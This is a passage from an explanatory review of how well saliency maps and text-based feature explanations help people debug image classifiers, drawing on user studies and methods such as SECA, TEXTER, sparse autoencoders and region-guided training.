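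Another test imitated a coding error that resets part of a trained network to random values. Several methods that modify the backward pass, including Guided Backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the network's higher layers, so resetting those layers could ruin the model's predictions and leave the map almost unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues also gave models images unlike anything in their training data. In some settings the maps looked much like those from a model trained on such images, so a practitioner could not have spotted the mismatch from the map.

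### When people see the bug but do not reject the model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. These were the median ratings for three of the models:

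| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but most gave its wrong predictions as their reason, and the saliency maps contributed little. This is reasonable when the failure is explicit, since anyone who can see that a model has named the wrong breed can reject it without a map.

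The model that relied on the background is a better test of what maps add. With every type of map, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings of the model varied widely, and some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, it had the same median rating as the model with no bug. Participants noticed the evidence for the bug but were not sure what to conclude from it.

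Everyone in this study saw saliency maps, so the study does not show how people would have rated the same models without them. Recommending a model for sale also differs from searching for a bug. A practitioner who saw a saliency map highlight the background could test the model on other backgrounds, which these participants could not do.

Müller reports that in another study by Adebayo's group, published in 2022, saliency maps led people to judge models more realistically when the bug was a spurious correlation, but not when it was wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar images. In the other cases, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

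A spurious feature that nobody suspects is harder to find. Anyone can see that a bamboo forest is not part of a dog, but a practitioner looking at a chest X-ray may not know that a highlighted metal token is worth investigating. Müller cites a 2018 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which some models relied on captions written on the images. People could not always tell from the saliency maps whether a model had used the caption or the picture, even though a caption has a clear location. A practitioner has reason to cover the caption and test the model again only if they already suspect the caption.

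### Predicting what a model will do

If a saliency map helps people understand a model, it should also help them predict what the model will do with a new image. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this online with 64 participants and a network that detects 20 kinds of object. Participants predicted whether the network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before answering, they could study 12 similar photographs: six in which the network had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported one that was not there. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples.

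Participants with saliency maps answered correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is small and barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. The maps drew attention to particular image features, which participants with maps mentioned more often. But knowing that a network is sensitive to a horse's legs isn't enough to predict whether it will find a horse half hidden behind a fence.

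Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience tasks closer to a developer's work. In the model-selection task, participants compared two models meant to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correct labels. The other had learned from photographs of cars, vans and trucks under the wrong label, so it actually detected cars. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs. They also chose which model to deploy in three situations.

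In the other task, participants saw a photograph and a copy with a large blurred patch and predicted whether the blur would change the model's answer. Im and colleagues described this task as preparation for bad weather or a worn camera.

Some participants had no maps, some saw maps only while studying the examples, and some also saw them for the test photographs. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers used an idealised map, drawn by simple rules so that photographs with the same correct answer mostly had the same pattern of highlights. It was meant to show the most that highlighting could achieve, since no real method could be expected to reveal as much about the answer.

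| Maps available | Correct: choosing a model | Correct: predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Idealised, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Idealised, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

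None of the maps produced a statistically significant improvement. The researchers set a strict threshold for significance because they were making several comparisons, and the result closest to it was that people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout did worse at choosing a model than people with no maps.

Maps may still be useful, because Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect modest effects. The percentages suggest that each group had only about six people. People who had the idealised map throughout scored 8 and 11 points higher than the group without maps. A larger study might have confirmed those gains or shown that they were due to chance. Im and colleagues could not have detected an improvement as small as the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found.

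Participants also described the models in their own words, and Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped them do so more accurately. The detailed results support this only for the idealised map in the model-selection task, where 42% of participants who had it mentioned how the models treated cars, compared with 17% of those without maps and 13% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blur task, maps seem to have hindered participants. The most useful observation was that blurring did not change the model's answer when it had detected no train or bus in the original photograph. Of those without maps, 83% mentioned this, compared with 33% of those with the idealised map and 13% of those with real maps. One Grad-CAM user thought the model had trouble with vehicles at certain angles. People who had a map for every photograph tended to read each one separately, which may have led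 them to overlook a simple pattern across the whole set.

### Where maps have helped

Müller's review explains some of these conflicting results by separating tasks about the model, such as debugging a classifier, from tasks about the image, such as using a classifier to identify a bird. Saliency maps rarely made people more accurate at tasks about the image, whether easy or difficult.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared showing saliency maps with showing no explanation. Among those, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found some harm. Many studies appear in more than one count, and the counts ignore effect size. Comparing the totals therefore does not show whether maps work, and the type of task is more informative.

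The most consistent evidence that saliency maps help comes from detecting bias. People who saw the maps were more likely to report that a model relied on a feature it should not have used, and were better at predicting the resulting errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a well-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing which regions it used. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that this model had only two classes and one obvious bias, so the result might not hold for a more complex network.

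Müller also discusses a 2022 paper by Colin and colleagues that reports three experiments in which people had to predict a model's answer. Saliency maps helped when the model was biased, and they helped people learn how a model told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help people work out why a model confused two similar species of fox. The maps for correct and incorrect fox predictions probably looked nearly identical, because the model used the same parts of the animal in both cases.

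This pattern fits the fact that saliency maps show which part of an image a model used, but not what it inferred from that part. If a model relies on the snow instead of the wolf, a map can explain the error by highlighting the snow. A map adds very little when the model relies on the right part of a fox but still misclassifies it.

Some of the evidence for bias detection is weaker than it looks. Müller includes the Delft study, which had no comparison group without maps. Müller also counts the dog-breed experiment as a benefit because people rated the biased model lower than the sound one, while Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that many people did not reject the biased model. Both descriptions are accurate, but a lower median rating is not enough for a company that wants to keep biased models off the market. Only about four of the 68 studies recruited AI experts, so practitioners are also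 poorly represented.

Whether people can spot a bug can depend on the saliency method. In a 2023 experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, also in Müller's review, people had to report whether a model relied on an unwanted artefact in the images. Grad-CAM helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance. Maps were also more useful for establishing that a model used the artefact than for ruling it out. Practitioners who look through maps as a last check before deployment should therefore investigate any suspicious map, but should not take a batch of ordinary-looking ones as proof that the model is sound.

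Even so, maps have advantages that are easy to undervalue in experiments with one planted bug and a fixed set of questions. They are quick to scan and can draw attention to a background that nobody suspected. They can also highlight things that nobody has named yet, such as a smudge on the lens or a strange texture in one corner, which a list of semantic features would miss.

Müller found that saliency maps did worse than other kinds of explanation, or than maps with something added, in 19 of the 25 studies that made such a comparison. Studies that combined maps with information about what the model had detected, such as similar image patches from other photographs, all found the combination more helpful than a map alone. This supports keeping the map and adding to it, since every successful combination included the location it provides.

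### Preference and performance in studies from 2026

Recent studies have tested new kinds of map on people, but they often measured preference or ease of use. Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, built an augmented-reality headset display that places heatmaps directly on the objects in a room. In a first study, six people with AI experience used it to inspect a detector searching for a television remote on a cluttered desk. One said that the heatmaps showed immediately which other objects could pass for a remote. A game controller lit up, for example, apparently because of its buttons. Maps are well suited to this kind of quick discovery. The detector had not made an error, since the controller's features were too weak to trigger a detection. Most of the six did not want written explanations from a language model added to the display, because they would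 add clutter and might contain invented reasons.

In a second study, 16 people compared the headset display with ordinary heatmaps on recorded images. They clearly preferred the headset and found it more engaging, but it took more effort. Their ratings of usability and trust did not differ significantly. These results come from questionnaires, so they do not show whether the headset helped people find more of the detector's weaknesses. Both versions included heatmaps, so the study compared ways of displaying them and did not test whether they help.

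*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) measured both preference and performance with 43 participants. The method divides an image into shapes, estimates how much each one contributes to the prediction, and describes it in words such as "large elongated structure". When participants compared maps side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM, the least popular, in 15.2%. But when they had to name the object in an image from the parts that a map left visible, they did at least as well with Grad-CAM (91.7% correct) as with MorphoSHAP (89.7%).

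That task is a poor guide to debugging because it rewards maps that reveal the object. For the woodpecker model, a faithful map would leave the cactus visible and hide the bird. Participants would answer "cactus", and the map would score poorly even though it exposed the bug. MorphoSHAP's descriptions also only partly explain what the model used. The method measures a shape's contribution by replacing it with grey, which removes its colour and texture along with its outline. If the model's score then falls, the region mattered, but the model may have relied on its colour even if the region is described as "elongated".

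Elisha and colleagues tested their labelled maps with 58 people. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five options. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept-based methods. The task measured performance at recognising which concept an explanation refers to. The study did not include ordinary saliency maps or ask anyone to find a bug, so it is unclear whether a label such as "yellow beak" would help a practitioner notice that a model relies too heavily on yellow.

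## How the features of an image model are put into words

A saliency map can mark the cactus behind a woodpecker, but a person or another program has to supply the word "cactus". Crowd workers supplied such words for the Delft debugging tool. Newer methods automatically search for phrases that match a model's internal features. In both cases, getting from the model's computation to a word takes several steps, and the meaning can change at any of them.

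### From highlighted regions to a table

The semantic features in the debugging tool came from SECA (Semantic Concept Extraction and Analysis), a method introduced in *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021). SECA starts with a trained classifier and a random sample of photographs. For each photograph, software records the predicted class and computes a saliency map. The researchers used SmoothGrad for the maps, but other methods would also work. Limiting the later steps to the areas the map highlights saves labour and excludes objects that the model seems to have ignored.

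Crowd workers then name what each map highlights. They draw a box around each recognisable thing and type one word to name it, plus words for attributes such as colour or texture. For a highlighted blue cross on an ambulance, a worker would enter "cross" and "blue". Three workers annotated each batch of ten photographs, because few workers covered every highlighted area. A batch took 28 minutes on average.

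Workers choose their own words, so software standardizes them. It corrects the spelling, turns each word into a vector that reflects its meaning, groups nearby vectors and gives each group one name. This merges "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach", but it also grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment, because the vectors contain no information about the photograph.

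The software then builds a table with one row per photograph and one column per feature. A photograph with a highlighted green cactus gets a 1 under "cactus", "green" and "green cactus", so a practitioner can check separately whether cacti, green things or only green cacti are associated with a class. Other columns record pairs of features and absences, such as "NOT cactus".

Finally, statistical tests identify the columns associated with particular predicted classes more than chance would explain. Rule mining finds larger sets of features that often accompany the same prediction. One mined rule linked a white vehicle side, a black tyre and an orange stripe to "ambulance". The researchers also tried decision trees, but with 78 features and only 300 photographs of pedestrians, the lower branches mostly fitted noise.

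### What the scores count

In the debugging tool, Balayn and colleagues gave each feature or combination three scores for the whole dataset and three for a single predicted class. This invented example covers 400 photographs:

| | Predicted gila woodpecker | Predicted another species | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cactus" highlighted | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| "Cactus" not highlighted | 15 | 345 | 360 |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

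The first overall score is how often the feature occurs. Here, "cactus" is in 40 of 400 photographs, or 10%. The second is how often the model is right when the feature occurs. If the model classifies 28 of those 40 photographs correctly, the score is 70%.

The scores for a class are calculated from the photographs that the model labels as that class. Of the 50 photographs it labels gila woodpecker, 35 (70%) have a highlighted cactus. If 25 of those 35 really show gila woodpeckers, the model is correct on 71% of the photographs with a highlighted cactus.

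A high share of correct predictions does not make a feature good. "Water" would score well for hooded mergansers, because the test photographs also show them on water. The class scores can also omit the cactus model's main failure. When the model labels a gila woodpecker without a cactus as a hairy woodpecker, that photograph is not among the 50, so the mistake does not lower either percentage. A practitioner has to find it in the confusion matrix.

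The third score, typicality, measures how strongly a feature goes with a predicted class. For single features and pairs, SECA uses a standard statistic called Cramér's *V*. With *a* and *b* as the counts in the first row of the table and *c* and *d* as those in the second, it is

$$V = \frac{|ad - bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{|35 \times 345 - 5 \times 15|}{\sqrt{40 \times 360 \times 50 \times 350}} \approx 0.76$$

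A value of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect association. For mined rules, SECA uses lift, which divides the observed count by the count expected by chance. If cacti and predictions were unrelated, about 40 × 50 / 400 = 5 photographs would have both a highlighted cactus and the label "gila woodpecker". The actual number is 35, so the lift is 35 / 5 = 7.

Features that separate the classes get higher typicality scores. If the maps highlighted a wing in half the photographs of every predicted species, "wing" would have a typicality of 0, however much the model relied on wings to recognise birds. A high score also does not prove that a feature caused the predictions. If every cactus stood against a pale sky that the maps also highlighted, "cactus" and "pale sky" would get the same score.

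### Testing SECA on planted biases

To test whether SECA recovers the features a model uses, Balayn and colleagues trained classifiers to predict pedestrians' gender and planted clues to it in the photographs. In one dataset, they stamped a date on photographs of one gender and a date and time on those of the other. SECA ranked "hour" and "minute" first, with a typicality of 0.93.

Another dataset was harder because neither the colour of the stamp nor its content was enough alone to tell women's photographs from men's. Women's photographs had white dates or yellow dates with times, and men's had the reverse. SECA ranked combinations such as "yellow hour" highest, at 0.60. It could separate colour from content because both varied in the photographs.

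SECA also found a bias that nobody had planted. On the unaltered photographs, the classifier relied mainly on hair length. A practitioner could address this by adding photographs of women with short hair and men with long hair.

The researchers annotated the maps themselves in these tests, which removed one source of error. They then gave crowd workers the maps of a model that recognises lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish that anglers often hold up for photos. The workers' descriptions still revealed the main background biases, such as water behind sharks and plates under lobsters. But at the finest level of detail, only 48% of the features the workers listed matched the researchers' own, and the workers found only 61% of the features on the researchers' list.

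Balayn and colleagues attribute most of this gap to vocabulary. Where they had written "shellfish", for example, workers had written "oyster" and "shrimp". The explanation is plausible, but a practitioner who looked up "shellfish" in the workers' table would have the same problem. The workers also knew some words the researchers had not used, such as "dorsal fin" and "caudal fin".

The level of detail can change which feature seems most important. When annotators named the parts of a shark separately, each part had a typicality of about 0.65 or less, below the 0.74 of the background features. When the researchers combined the parts into one feature, its typicality was 0.83. Someone reading the detailed list could conclude that the model relied more on the background than on the shark, only because the annotators had divided up the shark.

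About 300 annotated photographs were enough to recover nearly all features with a typicality above 0.2, and 100 were enough for those above 0.4. These tasks had only two or three classes, and a classifier with many more classes would probably need a larger sample.

### Adding up relevance over named parts

Software can replace the crowd workers if it can outline and name the parts of an image. *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (2019) used this approach for a network that recognises cities, labelling the objects in regions that Grad-CAM had selected. Two years later, Balayn and colleagues found such software too coarse for their purpose. It outlined an ambulance as a single object and labelled it a bus, without identifying the stripes and flashing light that the classifier probably used.

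In *Easy Interpretation of Image Classification Results with Feature-level Visualization*, Bhati, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from a fixed list of parts, such as the eyes, ears and body of a cat. Their method adds up the relevance that a saliency method assigns to the pixels of each part, then normalises the totals so that users can compare parts. A user can then ask how much the ears contributed to the label "Persian cat". They demonstrate the method with example scenarios and feedback from experts. This is better evidence that people find the scores intuitive than that the scores are faithful to the model.

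The choice of parts can greatly affect the result. Suppose a map of a gila woodpecker assigns 50 units of relevance to the cactus, 30 to the body and 20 to the head, but the list contains only parts of birds. If the software normalises over the listed parts, it gives the body 60% and the head 40%, and leaves out the cactus. Adding an "everything else" category would show that half the relevance lies outside the bird.

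A feature's size can also affect its rank. A large body can have more total relevance than a small eye because it covers more pixels, so ranking features by total relevance can give a different order than ranking them by relevance per pixel.

### TEXTER: translating a model's features into phrases

A more ambitious approach uses the classifier's internal numbers rather than a map of the photograph. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, translates the classifier's representation of the whole image into CLIP's shared space for images and text, then retrieves the nearest phrases. For one photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", it retrieved "cushions". The cushions took up much of the picture but were not necessarily the reason for the label.

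Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto address this problem with TEXTER, which they present in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026). Their method first isolates the features that contributed most to the prediction, then puts those features into words. For the same photograph, it produced the description "whisker spots".

TEXTER begins by scoring each neuron in a layer of the classifier. It applies Integrated Gradients to these neurons instead of to pixels, to estimate how much each one added to the score of the predicted class. It keeps the six neurons with the highest scores, the set *U*, and generates an image that activates them strongly:

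$$x_{\text{con}} = \arg\max_{x'} \left( \sum_{j \in U} f_j(x') - \lambda R(x') \right)$$

Here, *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x'*) is the activation of neuron *j* for a candidate image *x'*. The term *R* penalises unwanted solutions, and another constraint keeps the image's statistics close to those of natural photographs. The researchers call the result a concept image. It exaggerates whatever the chosen neurons respond to and omits most of the original scene.

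The classifier and CLIP represent images differently, so TEXTER learns a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that bring *Wf*(*x*) + *b* as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same training image. It then applies this mapping to the concept image and retrieves the phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the result.

The phrases come from a bank of 130 candidates. A language model writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class alone, and a second model that can process images writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class. TEXTER shows the best matches, so it can only return phrases that one of these models wrote.

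Users can also ask about a class the model did not predict, which could help with debugging. One classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect. For "stick insect", TEXTER returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier had mistaken twig-like pieces of background for an insect's limbs. A practitioner would still need the photograph to make that inference, because the phrases describe an insect that is not in the image.

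### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If one neuron responds to both cactus spines and striped feathers, neither phrase describes it fully. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the classifier's activations in terms of a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active for any image. Ideally, cactus spines and striped feathers then activate separate features.

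TEXTER uses a version that keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(f(x) - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{f}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The encoder turns the activations *f*(*x*) into the sparse list *z*, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from *z*. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Training uses no human names for the features, so they have to be named separately.

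Yamauchi and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to test whether five classifiers gave a concept image the same label as the original photograph. Three were convolutional networks, which build up features with small filters, and two were Transformers, which combine information from patches across the image.

| Classifier | Same label without sparse autoencoder | Same label with sparse autoencoder |
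|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79% | 48% |
| ViT (Transformer) | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (Transformer) | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder made the method workable for Transformers, whose raw neurons produced images that the classifiers rarely recognised, but it worsened the results for all three convolutional networks. These losses include a substantial fall from 79% to 48%, although Yamauchi and colleagues describe them as small.

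Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about faithfulness, because TEXTER builds the concept image from neurons that raise the score of the predicted class, so the classifier is likely to recognise it. The ResNet-18 classifier was on average more confident about the concept images than about the original photographs. This suggests that the concept images exaggerate some of the evidence rather than show all of it.

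### How well TEXTER's phrases scored

Yamauchi and colleagues used 100 photographs to compare TEXTER's phrases with those from Text-To-Concept and with phrases chosen at random from the phrase bank. They measured how similar the phrases were to the concept images in CLIP's space, then generated pictures from the phrases and compared those with the concept images. TEXTER did best on every measure with every classifier, though often by small margins. With ResNet-50, its average similarity in CLIP's space was 0.227, compared with 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for random phrases.

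This comparison strongly favours TEXTER because it uses TEXTER's own concept images. TEXTER chooses phrases to match the concept image, while Text-To-Concept chooses them to match the original photograph. The result confirms that TEXTER's translation step works roughly as intended, but it cannot show whether "whisker spots" was the reason for the label "cat".

### Do sparse features match human concepts?

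A sparse autoencoder learns its features without names, so they may not correspond to anything a person would name. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this by training autoencoders on the image representations of CLIP and DINOv2, another general-purpose vision model, and comparing the learned features with human annotations. One dataset contained bird photographs labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and the other contained everyday scenes labelled with objects.

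The first test was whether a feature was active on the same photographs that people had labelled with an attribute. An autoencoder may divide "striped belly" between a feature for stripes and another for bellies, so a second test matched small groups of features to one attribute. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. On the bird photographs, all the autoencoders did much worse than a simple classifier trained on the annotations, so the original representations held information about the attributes that the sparse features had not separated.

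A feature that seems to represent stripes may be responding to something else, such as the reeds that striped birds often perch on. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used image-editing software to make pairs of bird photographs that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. In the everyday scenes, they removed one type of object. A feature that represents stripes should switch on when stripes are added and off when they are removed, with the reeds unchanged.

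The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. On the bird photographs, autoencoders of the type that TEXTER uses matched the annotations better as the number of features grew to 2,048, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller number and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend using a moderate number of features and testing on edited images. Several existing measures of interpretability did not reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

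These experiments did not test TEXTER itself, and they depend on the quality of the human annotations. But they are a good reason to distrust a name based only on the photographs that activate a feature, because a feature active on every photograph of a cactus may respond to the desert rather than the cactus.

### When the word names the wrong property

SECA asks workers to name both objects and their attributes, but its table cannot show which the model used if the two always occur together. If monk parakeets are the only green birds in the test photographs, "green" and "green body" will be associated with the same predictions. ACE, an earlier method, groups similar image patches without naming them. One group contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark's stomach, so the model could have used the colour, the shark or both.

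A practitioner can test this by changing one property at a time. For the woodpecker model, they could tint the cactus brown, then replace it with a green object of another shape. If the brown cactus still produces "gila woodpecker" and the green object does not, the model probably relies on the shape. Editing can leave artefacts that affect the prediction, so it helps to make a similar edit to something irrelevant, such as the sky, for comparison. Klotz and colleagues checked their edits with a program and by hand.

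### When the right word is missing

A worker who does not know the term "primary coverts" may write "wing" or leave the area blank. In a Delft master's thesis, *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models*, Zeng (2021) proposed a platform where users of a bird-identification system learn about birds while they annotate. This might improve their vocabulary, but users who have learned which features experts use may also overlook features that only the model uses.

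TEXTER's phrase bank has a different weakness, because a language model wrote most of it from the class name. For a photograph of a bee-eater, two of the classifiers yielded phrases such as "pair bonding behavior" and "mating display". Yamauchi and colleagues take this as a sign that these classifiers use relations between objects. But the classifiers may only have responded to two birds close together, and the bank may have had no plainer phrase for that.

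Removing the top phrase from the bank and rerunning the method shows how easily a missing word goes unnoticed, because the method still returns the next-best match. A broader check is to predict the model's labels for new photographs from the named features alone. If the predictions often fail on one group of photographs, the model is probably using an unnamed feature for that group.

Another option, introduced in *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is to reserve part of a sparse autoencoder for concepts that the user specifies and leave the rest free to capture features the user didn't specify. People still have to inspect those features to work out what they represent.

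### When the words describe the photograph

The "cushions" explanation was probably true of the picture, so checking it against the photograph would not reveal the mistake. Training a program to detect named concepts in a model's activations has a related problem. Ding and colleagues train theirs with labels for which concepts are in each image. If the program detects "beard", the activations contain information about beards, but the model may not use that information for its prediction.

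One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to two models that classify the same photograph correctly in different ways. For a photograph of a gila woodpecker on a cactus, these could be the Delft model and a model trained on birds with varied backgrounds. If both explanations consist of "cactus", the method is probably describing the photograph rather than the models.

Another test is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. Ding and colleagues do this inside the model by editing concept scores to correct wrong predictions. In one test, Yamauchi and colleagues link phrases to regions of the photograph, then delete or insert those regions.

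### When the saliency map is wrong

SECA's workers describe whatever the map highlights, including its errors. In one of the pedestrian datasets with planted text, "coat" had a statistically significant typicality of 0.19. Maps highlighted a coat in 13% of the photographs of women and 2% of those of men. Balayn and colleagues judged that "coat" was probably noise, because the coats were always next to the text that the model had learned to use. A reader can't tell this from the word alone, and a coat is a believable clue for a gender classifier.

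The reported results include only features with a typicality above 0.2, which excludes "coat". This cut-off can also exclude a real feature that affects only a few photographs, and rare failures were the hardest for practitioners to explain in the debugging study.

Repeating the annotation with a second saliency method would expose some of these errors, since a feature that appears with only one method is suspect. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence, because they can share a flaw. Covering the coats and leaving the text in place would test a suspect feature directly.

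Features that the map misses are harder to catch, and hiring more workers will not help. A practitioner can look for these features by covering every region the workers named. If the model still gives the same label with the same confidence, it may be using something the map did not show.

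## How experts judge and correct features given as words or as image regions

A practitioner may find that a bird classifier uses a red crown but not know whether it should. An ornithologist would know, and could respond either to a list of named features or to regions marked on photographs. Balayn and colleagues report that in the interviews that shaped the Delft tool, a few practitioners insisted on textual explanations, partly because they expected domain experts to find it easier to judge features given as words. No domain expert took part in the debugging sessions that followed, so the study cannot show whether experts judge features more easily or more accurately from words than from pictures.

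The practitioners disagreed about whether they needed an expert's knowledge. Some wanted to understand the subject before looking at the model, while others relied on what they already knew about the subject to decide which features looked wrong.

### Why words might suit an expert

An expert can treat a semantic feature as a claim, such as "the model uses 'cactus' to recognise gila woodpeckers", and accept or reject it. With a highlighted patch, the expert has to interpret it before judging it, and two experts may interpret it differently. An expert or practitioner can also check a semantic feature against a written list, such as the "wiki" page in the Delft tool.

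One judgement about a word can cover many photographs. If saliency maps highlight a cactus in 40 photographs, an ornithologist can reject the word "cactus" once instead of inspecting all 40 maps. A practitioner can also email a list of words, so the ornithologist doesn't have to install a debugging tool or learn what the colours of a heatmap mean.

Suppose an ornithologist receives three entries from such a list. They reject "cactus" for gila woodpeckers because it is not part of the bird. They accept "red crown" for the same species as a field mark, perhaps adding that only the males have it. The third entry, "red body" for pine grosbeaks, is true of the males, but the females are yellowish.

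The answer about "red body" is the most useful of the three because it shows that the training photographs probably lack females and that the correction is to add some. It neither accepts nor rejects the feature. If a practitioner recorded it as a rejection and trained the model to ignore red, the model would lose a good clue to the males and learn nothing about the females.

A single saliency map would be less likely to prompt this answer. On a photograph of a male pine grosbeak, it would highlight the bird's body, and the ornithologist would have little reason to object. But a page of training photographs would probably reveal the missing females as well as the phrase would, since anyone who knew the species would notice that every bird was red.

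### Drawing corrections on the image

An expert can also correct a model by marking the image regions it should use. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFuse, a tool built for this purpose. The researchers first interviewed five engineers who build image models. The engineers could often see that a saliency map was unreasonable but did not know how to change the model to fix it. One wanted a drawing application for guiding the model to features it had missed.

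DeepFuse uses an object detector to list the things in the highlighted areas, such as people, bicycles and ties. The user chooses which are relevant to the task, and the software sorts the saliency maps into reasonable and unreasonable ones. For each unreasonable map, it suggests a boundary around the relevant object, which the user can accept or redraw. The software then trains the model further with these boundaries.

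Ordinary training reduces a prediction loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Training with marked regions adds a second loss for attention in the wrong place. In its simplest form, the total is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_i (1 - A_i)\, M_i(x)^2$$

Here *M<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the brightness of the saliency map at location *i* of image *x*. *A<sub>i</sub>* is 1 inside the area the user marked and 0 outside it, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If the user outlines the woodpecker and the map has a value of 0.8 at a location on the cactus, that location adds 0.64*λ* to the loss. Locations on the bird add nothing. The map depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce the penalty by adjusting them until the cactus contributes less to the prediction.

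Another common choice is the squared difference between the marked area and the map, (*A<sub>i</sub>* − *M<sub>i</sub>*)². This penalises attention to the cactus in the same way, but also penalises dark areas inside the boundary. A location on the bird with a map value of 0.1 would add 0.81, so training would push the model to use the whole bird. Sun and colleagues chose a more elaborate loss called RES-G, designed to tolerate imprecise or incomplete boundaries.

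The test of DeepFuse used a model that classified people in photographs as male or female and had a bug planted in it. A green star was added to a third of the training photographs of men, but in the validation and test photographs, the star appeared only on women. Twelve people with experience of building image models then corrected the model's attention, each spending about 25 minutes on the corrections.

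| | Accuracy | Share of maps judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Further training without marked regions | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Further training with marked regions (average of 12) | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Further training produced most of the gain in accuracy, and the participants' boundaries added about four percentage points. The star marked women in both the test photographs and the validation photographs, on which participants drew their boundaries. If the further training used the validation photographs, a model could have improved its test score by learning that a star means "female". The rise in reasonable maps is therefore better evidence than the gain in accuracy that the boundaries made the model rely less on the star.

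Six of the twelve participants said that deciding which parts of an image the model should use was subjective, even though they were model builders and recognising a person in a photograph takes no special knowledge. Sun and colleagues expect a greater need for guidelines in tasks that require domain expertise, such as diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays.

### What to do with a radiologist's box

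In medical imaging, experts often mark a finding with a rectangle because tracing its outline takes much longer. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) guides a model's Grad-CAM maps with coarse boxes that radiologists drew on chest X-rays. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) warns that such boxes also enclose normal tissue. A loss that required the map to fill the box would therefore teach the model to treat healthy tissue as evidence of disease.

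Both papers avoid this by allowing the map to cover only part of the box. *Explanation-Aware Learning* also discards the weaker half of the map's values before computing the loss, so that faint noise does not affect it. *Learning from the Right Regions* compares the map for each abnormality only with the boxes for that abnormality. Otherwise, a model could reduce the loss for one disease by using signs of another.

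*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compares two losses using boxes that the researchers deliberately enlarged. The Energy loss only discourages the model from using features outside the box, while the *L*<sub>1</sub> loss also encourages even attention within it. Models trained with the *L*<sub>1</sub> loss got markedly worse as the boxes grew, but those trained with the Energy loss hardly changed. An expert's rough marks can therefore be good enough, provided the training method does not treat them as exact outlines. The models also needed boxes for only some of the training images.

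Unlike the ornithologist, the radiologists did not review the features a particular model had learned. They marked where the disease was, which they could do before anyone had trained a model. Their boxes can still discourage a shortcut that nobody suspects, such as relying on a metal token, because the token lies outside the box. But *Learning from the Right Regions* applies its loss only to images that show an abnormality and have a box for it, so the loss would not penalize a model for treating the token as a sign of health on a healthy patient's X-ray.

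### Striking concepts from a list

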